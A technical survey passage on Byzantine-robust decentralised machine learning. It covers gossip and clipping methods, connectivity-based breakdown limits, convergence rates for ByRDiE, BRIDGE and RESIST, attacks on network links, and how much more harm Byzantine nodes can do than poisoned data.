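*Reliable broadcast* prevents a Byzantine node from making different honest nodes accept different vectors. The second algorithm tolerates as many Byzantine nodes as any algorithm can, but its guarantee is much looser. With 100 nodes, ten of them Byzantine, its C is 4.2, compared with a lower limit of 0.22.

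Averaging agreement is enough for learning. In each round, the nodes compute gradients, run averaging agreement on them, take a step, and then run averaging agreement on their models. The models end up as close together as desired, and the length of the average honest gradient is at most about C · K, where K is the largest difference between two honest gradients at the same model.

Conversely, any algorithm with this learning guarantee also solves averaging agreement when each node j has the loss ‖w − xⱼ‖², where xⱼ is its input vector. The two problems are therefore equivalent, and the limits on C also apply to learning without a server.

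El-Mhamdi and colleagues measured how much this slows training when f = 1. When the nodes had similar data, training with minimum-diameter averaging was at most 1.7 times slower than with plain averaging. The trimmed-mean version, which sends extra messages, was more than ten times slower.

### Sparse networks and the position of the attacker

The screening methods above give a neighbour's model full weight or none. *Clipping* instead limits how far a neighbour's model can move a node's own. For example, a node with value 5 and a clipping distance of 1 treats a neighbour's value of 100 as 6. *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (2024) points out that ClippedGossip, an early clipping method, chooses this distance by a rule that requires knowing which nodes are honest.

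*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via Remove-then-Clip Aggregation* (Yang and Ghaderi, 2024) avoids the problem by having each node first remove the neighbours whose models are furthest from its own, up to a limit on their total weight, and then choose the clipping distance from those that remain. The node adds the removed neighbours' weight to that of its own model. The guarantee requires the honest nodes to form a connected network and the Byzantine weight around each of them to be small. The final squared gradient norm is of order δζ²/γ², where δ is the limit on the Byzantine weight, ζ limits how far any honest gradient is from the average, and γ measures how quickly averaging spreads information. Heterogeneity therefore increases the error more in a poorly connected network.

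*Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2024) analyses how much Byzantine weight a network can tolerate. The analysis uses the network's *algebraic connectivity* λ, the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of a matrix built from the links between honest nodes. For a connected network, λ is small when removing a few links would split it. If b is the largest total weight of Byzantine neighbours at any honest node, no method can guarantee an improvement on every network with 2b ≥ λ.

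When every pair of nodes is linked with weight 1, λ equals the number of honest nodes and b = f, so the limit is one Byzantine node in three. The two triangles have λ = 2, so with f = 1 they are exactly at the limit, which is consistent with screening failing there.

Below the limit, their method shrinks the disagreement to zero at a constant rate, while the average of the honest models drifts by a bounded total amount. Gaucher and colleagues note that further rounds of averaging can still raise the total error. This also happens with trimming in the running example, where the honest models' mean squared distance from 6 is 0.24 after the first round and 0.31 once they agree on 6.56.

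Because λ depends only on links between honest nodes, the same network can be safe or unsafe depending on which nodes are Byzantine. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (2025) describes this dependence and the need for a highly connected graph as weaknesses of methods for sparse networks. *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2026) explains that the position of the Byzantine nodes makes no difference in a fully linked network with equal weights.

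### Stricter and looser forms of agreement

Honest nodes can also agree exactly in every round. In *Model-Consistent Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Federated Learning for Collaborative Missions* (2026), nodes first run a protocol that gives every honest node the same set of at least n − f updates, even if messages are late or a Byzantine node sends conflicting versions. With ten nodes and f = 3, the set has at least seven updates, at most three of them false. The honest nodes then apply the same robust rule to this set and get identical models. El-Mhamdi and colleagues consider full consensus too resource-intensive for models with billions of parameters.

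*Resilient Decentralized Preconditioned Stochastic Proximal Optimization with Gradient Sketching over Time-Varying Networks* (2026) replaces the constraint that neighbours' models be equal with a penalty proportional to the distance between them, on the grounds that strict equality would let Byzantine nodes compromise the system. With one parameter, a neighbour at 100 then has no more influence than one at 10. However, honest nodes may not fully agree. For example, two honest nodes with data means of 4 and 8 settle at 5 and 7 under a penalty of |w₁ − w₂|.

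*Reputation-Based Byzantine-Resilient Vector Consensus without Prespecified Fault Bounds* (2026) removes the need to choose f. The nodes keep a record of their neighbours' behaviour, and the honest nodes' disagreement shrinks to a bounded level. The disagreement shrinks to zero if the Byzantine messages stay far enough from the honest ones, but an attacker can violate this condition by imitating honest nodes.

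### Learning or raising an alarm

Robust rules lose accuracy when nobody attacks, so *VALID* (Bakshi, Ghasvarianjahromi et al., 2024) changes the guarantee. If every node is honest, the nodes must converge to the pooled minimiser. If some are Byzantine, each honest node must either end up near an acceptable model or raise an alarm.

The nodes first train by ordinary decentralised gradient descent, without screening, and then check the result:

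1. Each node checks that its neighbours sent everyone the same models and gradients, and that each new model follows from the previous messages. To save communication, the nodes compare short numerical fingerprints of their records. They reveal the keys to these fingerprints only after committing to them, so a Byzantine node can't prepare a matching forgery.
2. The nodes check that the final gradients add up to zero and that their mean squared length is at most δ, a limit on heterogeneity that everyone knows in advance.
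3. They pass on any alarm, so that one node's alarm reaches the others.

A Byzantine node that behaves like an honest node with plausible data passes all these checks, for the same reason as in the proof of Theorem 1. Bakshi and colleagues therefore accept any model that would be the pooled minimiser for some plausible data at the Byzantine nodes. When all five nodes in the running example are honest, the final gradients are 3, 2, 0, −1 and −4, with a mean square of 6. If δ = 6 and node 5 is Byzantine, the acceptable models run from 5 to 7. Node 5 can produce any of these models by claiming a mean between 1 and 11, but claiming 476 would set off the alarm.

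Bakshi and colleagues prove that no protocol with this kind of guarantee can shrink the acceptable range, at least when the possible data are varied enough. In the example, VALID's worst error when no alarm is raised is 1, compared with 0.67 for the trimmed mean. But when node 5 is honest, VALID returns 7, while the trimmed mean returns 6.67.

The theorem assumes strongly convex losses. Its only requirement on the network is that the honest nodes form a connected network among themselves, so it covers the two triangles with one Byzantine node, where screening can fail. With high probability, the squared distance between the accepted models and an acceptable one falls in proportion to 1/T over T rounds, the same rate as without Byzantine nodes.

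A single Byzantine node can stop the learning at any time by sending inconsistent messages. The honest nodes can then switch to a robust algorithm or look for the attacker. A Byzantine node can also interfere while the nodes exchange alarms, so that some honest nodes accept their models and others raise the alarm. Even then, the guarantee requires all accepted models to be close to one acceptable model.

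## Convergence to the minimiser of the statistical risk

Screening can make the honest nodes agree on one model, but that model depends on weights that are unknown and that an attacker can influence. The weights matter much less if all honest data come from one distribution, because every honest node's local risk estimates the same function, the statistical risk R(w).

Take any weights αᵢ that add up to 1, fixed before the data arrive. For every model w,

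E[Σ αᵢ · Rᵢ(w)] = Σ αᵢ · R(w) = R(w), where the sums run over the honest nodes.

The weighted average of the local risks has the same expectation whether the weights are equal or very uneven. As m grows, each local risk approaches R, so the weighted average does too. If the losses are convex, the minimiser of that average then approaches the statistical minimiser.

An attacker picks its messages after seeing the data, so the weights are not fixed in advance. This is easy to handle for the squared loss, because the output is a weighted average of the honest nodes' data means and so can't be further from the true mean than the worst of them. With 18 honest nodes, the worst error is typically about 2σ/√m, which also goes to zero as m grows.

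### Why this does not contradict the impossibility theorem

The impossibility theorem still holds for every finite m. What changes is the size of the unavoidable error. With f nodes at −1, f at 1 and the rest at 0, that error was f/(n − f). When all the data come from one distribution, the nodes' means typically lie about σ/√m from the true mean, so the error is about

f/(n − f) · σ/√m.

Suppose the four clinics measure changes in blood pressure with a standard deviation of 10. One lying clinic can force an error of about 0.33 if each clinic has 100 patients, and about 0.033 if each has 10,000. With 10,000 patients each, the clinics still can't return the honest minimiser, but the error hardly matters, because three honest clinics would miss the true effect by about 0.058 through sampling error alone.

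However, convergence as m grows is a weak requirement, because a node that ignores every message and trains only on its own data also converges to the statistical minimiser, with an error of order 1/√m. Cooperation helps only if the error falls faster than that, so the useful results are those that establish convergence rates.

### The best rate with a server

Yin and colleagues settled the rate for a server in 2018. For strongly convex losses, gradient descent with the coordinate-wise trimmed mean ends at a distance from the statistical minimiser of order

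f/(n√m) + 1/√(nm),

leaving out logarithms and factors that depend on the number of parameters. The second term is the error that nm honest samples would leave. The first is the price of robustness, and since f is the number of nodes the rule trims for, the guarantee includes it even when nobody attacks.

For n = 100, m = 10,000 and f = 10, both terms are 0.001, while a single node working alone has an error of order 0.01. The two terms are equal when f = √n. When f is smaller than √n, Byzantine nodes don't change the order of the error.

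The error of the coordinate-wise median has an additional term of order 1/m. If the data are skewed, the average of m samples has a slightly skewed distribution, whose median differs from its mean by an amount of order 1/m. This term is negligible for 100 nodes with 10,000 samples each, but for 1,000 phones with ten photos each it is 0.1, ten times the sampling term.

Yin and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can improve on the trimmed mean's rate in its dependence on f, n and m. The argument for the first term is a statistical version of indistinguishable executions. In the example with the 100 nodes, if σ = 1, the honest nodes' means have a standard deviation of 0.01 around the true mean. Suppose the true mean is either 0 or 0.0028. The two bell curves for the nodes' means overlap by about 89%. An attacker who controls a random tenth of the nodes can have them report values from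 the part where the curves differ, so that the true and false reports together have the same distribution in both cases. Any estimate is then at least 0.0014 away from one of the two candidate means.

This attack needs only invented data, so when all honest data come from one distribution, poisoning is as harmful as Byzantine behaviour, up to a constant factor.

### ByRDiE: one parameter at a time

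Yang and Bajwa's ByRDiE was an early attempt to get a statistical guarantee without a server. Su and Vaidya's weighted guarantee covers only models with one parameter, so ByRDiE splits the training into one-parameter problems by *coordinate descent*, which minimises a function by adjusting one parameter at a time while holding the others fixed.

Suppose the statistical risk is x² + xy + y² − 3x, with its minimum at (2, −1). Starting from (0, 0), minimising over x gives x = 1.5, and then minimising over y gives y = −0.75. The next pass gives x = 1.875 and y ≈ −0.94, and further passes approach the minimum.

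In ByRDiE, the honest nodes solve each of these small problems together, using T rounds of screening and gradient steps per parameter. As T grows without limit, they agree on a minimiser of some weighted average of the honest local risks along that coordinate. The weights can differ between coordinates and between passes.

Using different weights in different coordinates can produce a model that minimises no weighted average if the losses are arbitrary, as in the earlier example with three parameters. When the honest nodes' data come from one distribution, however, their risks nearly agree in every coordinate. If sampling makes the coefficient of x vary between −2.9 and −3.1, instead of being exactly −3, every choice of weights gives a first coordinate between 1.45 and 1.55.

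Yang and Bajwa's Theorem 3 makes this precise for all coordinates and all passes at once. It assumes that the loss stays below some limit C and that the models stay in a bounded region. Let ā² be the largest value of Σ αᵢ² over all coordinates and passes. Then the statistical risk of each screened one-parameter solution is within ε of the best possible along its coordinate, with probability above

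1 − 2 · exp(−4|H|mε²/(c₁²|H|ā² + ε²) + |H| · log(c₂/ε) + d · log(c₃/ε)),

where c₁ = 8C and the other two constants also depend on |H|, d and the steepness of the loss. The proof has four steps:

1. For fixed weights and a fixed model, the weighted risk is a sum of independent, bounded terms. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far such sums stray from their expectation, gives a probability of at most 2 · exp(−2mε²/(C² · Σ αᵢ²)) that the error reaches ε.
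2. The true weights are unknown, so the bound has to hold for all weights at once. Yang and Bajwa cover the possible weights with a fine grid, apply the inequality at each grid point and add up the failure probabilities. This produces the term with |H|.
3. A second grid, over the possible models, produces the term with d.
4. If the weighted risk is within ε/2 of the statistical risk everywhere, then minimising the first brings the second to within ε of its minimum.

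Theorem 4 extends the result from single coordinates to the finished model. Each update lowers the statistical risk by at least the squared slope along that coordinate divided by 2L, minus the error from Theorem 3, where L limits how fast the gradient can change. Because the risk is bounded below, all the slopes eventually become small, which for a convex risk means the model is nearly optimal. The final excess risk is below ε with a probability of the same form, but with larger constants. The number of passes needed is proportional to 1/ε.

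Both theorems let T go to infinity. For T = 1, the setting that learned fastest in their experiments, Yang and Bajwa prove that the models converge to the statistical minimiser as the numbers of passes and samples grow, but give no convergence rate.

### How many samples the network is worth

Treating |H| and d as fixed and leaving out logarithms, Yang and Bajwa summarise Theorem 4 as an excess risk of order 1/√m_eff, where m_eff = m/ā² is the *effective sample size*. It is the number of samples that a single computer would need for the same rate. With 18 honest nodes:

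| Weights | ā² | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| equal | 0.056 | 18m |
| 1/2 on one node, the rest shared equally | 0.265 | 3.8m |
| all on one node | 1 | m |

Several sets of weights can produce the same output, and the most even set gives the best bound. In the running example, when node 5 reported a mean of 7.5, Algorithm 1 returned 6.5 with weights of 1/24, 1/3, 1/3 and 7/24, which give an effective sample size of 3.2m. Weights of 0.15, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.35 also produce 6.5 but give an effective sample size of 3.6m, closer to the 4m of equal weights.

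The theorem doesn't rule out the last row of the table, so it doesn't by itself guarantee that cooperating beats training alone. Su and Vaidya's bounds on the weights do guarantee this for one-parameter models on a fully connected network. With 18 honest nodes and f = 2, at least 16 weights are 1/32 or more, so the effective sample size is at least 3.4m, though this is still far below 18m.

Treating |H| and d as fixed also hides large factors in the error. Solving the probability formula for ε gives an error proportional to √((|H| + d)/m_eff), and the step from Theorem 3 to Theorem 4 multiplies it by another factor of d. For a linear classifier on images of 784 pixels, d√(|H| + d) exceeds 20,000. With equal weights and many more nodes than parameters, the |H| under the root cancels the gain in m_eff, and the bound is no better than for a single node. The theorems show that the error shrinks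 as data accumulate, but not how large it is for a realistic amount of data.

### BRIDGE: all parameters at once

For BRIDGE-T, the version that screens with the trimmed mean, Fang and colleagues prove that with strongly convex losses the honest nodes' models end within a distance of order

(1/λ) · √(d · ā²/m)

of the statistical minimiser, up to logarithms, where λ is a lower limit on the curvature of the loss. The proof follows the point on which the honest nodes are converging and splits each round into three effects, for a step size ρ:

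- A gradient step on the statistical risk itself would shrink the distance D to the minimiser by at least λρD.
- The weighted honest gradient differs from the true one by some sampling error s, which can push the point away by at most ρs.
- The nodes compute their gradients at slightly different models. This also pushes the point away, but the effect vanishes as the nodes reach agreement.

The pull and the push balance at D = s/λ, and s is of order √(d · ā²/m).

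Fang and colleagues describe BRIDGE's rates as matching those of ByRDiE, but their theorem bounds the distance to the minimiser, while ByRDiE's bounds the excess risk. Near a smooth minimum the risk grows with the square of the distance, so BRIDGE's excess risk is of order 1/m_eff, compared with 1/√m_eff for ByRDiE. For an effective sample size of 10,000, these are 0.0001 and 0.01, before constants. ByRDiE's slower rate probably reflects its proof, because Yang and Bajwa's analysis doesn't use the strong convexity that their example regulariser, (λ/2)‖w‖², gives the loss.

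For non-convex losses the guarantee is local. Fang and colleagues assume that the statistical risk is strongly convex in a ball around every point where its gradient is zero. Taken literally, this excludes any network with saddle points and even the loss (w² − 1)², whose slope is also zero at the peak between its two minima. The proof seems to need the assumption only around the one point that the nodes approach. The nodes must start close enough to that point, and the ball must be wide enough to hold every model they might reach before they agree. The bound on how far they stray contains the same pessimistic network constant as the consensus theorem, so the proof may require extremely small steps.

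### Attacks on links

An attacker may control connections instead of nodes. In *RESIST*, Fang, Dixit and colleagues (2025) study *man-in-the-middle attacks*, in which the attacker alters messages on up to b incoming links of every node and can choose different links in every round. Byzantine nodes are a special case, because a node that sends false values looks to its neighbours like an honest node whose outgoing messages have all been altered.

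RESIST uses the same trimmed mean as BRIDGE but repeats it J − 1 times before each gradient step, which lets information spread despite the changing attack. With J = 2 it is almost the same as BRIDGE, but with a constant step size.

Tolerating the stronger attacker requires a better-connected network. After any 2b incoming links are deleted at every node, at least two nodes must still be able to reach all the others. Four fully linked nodes are enough for BRIDGE with f = 1, but RESIST with b = 1 needs five. With four, the deletions can leave each node with one incoming link and split the network into two pairs.

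For strongly convex losses, the distance to the minimiser shrinks by a constant factor per gradient step, down to some remaining error, whereas for BRIDGE it shrinks roughly as 1/t after t rounds. If all nodes have the same loss, as in the limit of infinitely many samples from one distribution, the convergence is exact. Fang, Dixit and colleagues point out that REDGRAF, an earlier robust method that also converges at a constant rate, guarantees convergence only to a neighbourhood of the minimiser even with identical losses.

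RESIST has the same statistical rate as BRIDGE, between 1/√m and 1/√(nm), and extends the result to losses that satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition and to smooth non-convex losses. As with BRIDGE, the rate holds because the algorithm implicitly minimises a weighted empirical risk whose expectation is the statistical risk.

### What the experiments tested

Yang and Bajwa came closest to testing the statistical theorems in an experiment that varied the number of samples per node. Fifty nodes, each pair linked with probability 1/2, trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 5s from 8s in the MNIST data. Ten nodes were Byzantine and broadcast random numbers between 0 and 1. The others held 10, 20 or 30 images each. ByRDiE was more accurate than nodes that trained alone, while ordinary decentralised gradient descent failed.

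In a smaller network of 20 nodes with ten samples each, accuracy fell as the number of Byzantine nodes rose from one to four. Yang and Bajwa attribute this to fewer samples contributing to the result, in line with the effective sample size. With five or more Byzantine nodes, many nodes had too few neighbours for the screening to work.

They also trained a small neural network on ten nodes, one of them Byzantine, to classify iris flowers. ByRDiE reached 95% accuracy after 19 passes on average, compared with 17 for coordinate descent on a single computer.

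Fang and colleagues spread the 60,000 MNIST training images over 50 nodes and trained a linear classifier for all ten digits. Without any faults, but with the screening set for f = 1, the final accuracies were:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Decentralised gradient descent, no screening | 87.8% |
| BRIDGE-T (trimmed mean) | 87.6% |
| BRIDGE-M (median) | 87.3% |
| BRIDGE-K (Krum) | 86.9% |
| BRIDGE-B (Krum, then trimmed mean) | 83.1% |

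With two or four Byzantine nodes sending random vectors, the unscreened method failed, but all four variants still learned usable models. ByRDiE also withstood two Byzantine nodes, but it needed thousands of times as much communication as BRIDGE-T. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of colour photographs, BRIDGE-T came close to 39% accuracy, about the best a linear classifier achieves. With a convolutional neural network, the trimmed mean and the median stayed close to the accuracy of training on one computer, while Krum got stuck at a poor solution once there were two Byzantine nodes.

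The attacks in these experiments were mild, since random vectors are easy to screen out. The CIFAR-10 test in Yang and colleagues' overview used them too. Reversed gradients did far more damage in Zhang and colleagues' 2026 experiments, where the robust rule IOS failed when used alone, even though every node had the same mix of digits, the favourable case for the theory. The early results show that screening works against crude faults, but they are little evidence of how it performs against a capable attacker. Fang, Dixit and colleagues tried several attack strategies on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and report that RESIST performed well, with accuracy on MNIST comparable to that of other robust methods.

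### When the nodes' distributions differ

The results so far assume that all nodes draw their data from the same distribution. If node i's data have mean μᵢ and these means differ, the expectation of the weighted average is Σ αᵢμᵢ, which depends on the weights. More samples then bring each node's estimate closer to its own μᵢ but don't reduce the differences between the means.

Suppose the four clinics serve different populations, whose true effects are typically 1 away from the overall average, and the standard deviation within each clinic is still 10. A clinic's observed mean then typically differs from the average by √(1 + 100/m), and one lying clinic can force an error of about a third of that:

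| Patients per clinic | Error, one population | Error, different populations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| 10,000 | 0.033 | 0.34 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0033 | 0.33 |

Extra patients help until the sampling error is about as large as the real differences between clinics, which here happens at 100 patients per clinic. After that, almost all of the error comes from heterogeneity, and more patients cannot remove it. Even with infinitely many patients, the clinics' risks would be fixed but different losses, so the impossibility theorem would still apply and the exact minimiser would remain unattainable.

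Fang and colleagues tested BRIDGE-T on data its theory doesn't cover by giving each of the 50 nodes images of a single digit, with five nodes per digit. Accuracy was as good as with mixed data for zero or two Byzantine nodes, but dropped by about nine percentage points with four. They explain that, in the worst case, all four Byzantine nodes hold the same digit, so training loses 80% of that digit's images. When each node held two digits, with ten nodes per digit, four Byzantine nodes did not visibly reduce accuracy.

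This pattern fits the redundancy count of 2f + 1. Five nodes per digit are enough for f = 2, and ten are enough for f = 4. The match may be a coincidence, since the attackers sent only random vectors and the trimmed mean does not make full use of redundancy. BRDSO, a method designed for data that differ between nodes, lost about as much accuracy as BRIDGE-T.

### Byzantine nodes and poisoned data

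When honest nodes have different data distributions, Byzantine nodes can also do more harm than poisoned ones. Boudou and colleagues show this by splitting the excess statistical risk into two parts. The *optimisation error* is the gap between the model's empirical risk and the minimum empirical risk. The *generalisation error* is the gap between the model's risk on unseen data and its risk on the training data. Poisoning can increase the optimisation error as much as Byzantine behaviour can, up to constants, but Byzantine behaviour can increase the generalisation error more.

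They measure it through *uniform stability*, the largest change in the loss on any data point when one honest training sample changes. The expected generalisation error can't exceed this number. After T rounds of gradient descent with steps of size ρ, on convex losses whose gradients are no longer than C, the limits are:

- 2ρC²T · (√κ + 1/((n − f)m)) with Byzantine nodes, for any aggregation rule with robustness coefficient κ
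- 2ρC²T · (f/(n − f) + 1/((n − f)m)) with poisoned nodes, for SMEA, a rule that averages the n − f gradients with the smallest spread

An example with 15 nodes, five of them Byzantine, shows where the gap comes from. Each sample is a number z between −1 and 1, and the loss of a model w is z · w, so the gradient is z. Five honest nodes hold only 1s, and the other five honest nodes hold only −1s. The honest gradients average to 0, so the model should not move.

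The Byzantine nodes all send 2. The ten values with the smallest spread are now the five 2s and the five 1s, with a variance of 1/4, compared with 1 for the ten honest values. SMEA averages them to 1.5, so the model moves by 1.5ρ in every round. If a single honest sample changes from 1 to 0, the Byzantine nodes detect the slightly different message and switch to sending a huge number. SMEA then discards their values and averages the ten honest ones, so the model hardly moves. Changing one sample therefore changes the final model by about 1.5ρT.

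Poisoned nodes can do neither. Their gradients must lie between −1 and 1, and they can't react during training because they chose their data before it began. Their limit in this example is about ρT.

For f between n/3 and n/2, Boudou and colleagues prove that the worst Byzantine attack on SMEA causes a larger generalisation error than the worst poisoning attack, by a factor of order (n − f)/√(f(n − 2f)). This factor equals 2 at f = n/3 and exceeds √n/2 as f approaches n/2. For f < n/3 they have only simulations. The Byzantine attack was worse in every simulation with 15 nodes and one to seven attackers, but whether the gap for f < n/3 is more than a constant factor is an open question.

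The first term in both limits does not depend on m. This is consistent with the convergence theorems because uniform stability concerns the worst possible datasets, and the attack relies on honest nodes that hold opposite data. The proof of the gap in generalisation error also uses one sample per node and different distributions at different nodes. If all nodes drew many samples from one distribution, their gradients would nearly coincide, and an attacker could move the average only slightly without being discarded.

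Boudou and colleagues suggest closing the gap with *zero-knowledge proofs*, which let a node show that it computed its update correctly from data it committed to at the start, without revealing the data. A Byzantine node could then do no more than a poisoned one. It could still commit to invented data, so the server would need a robust rule.
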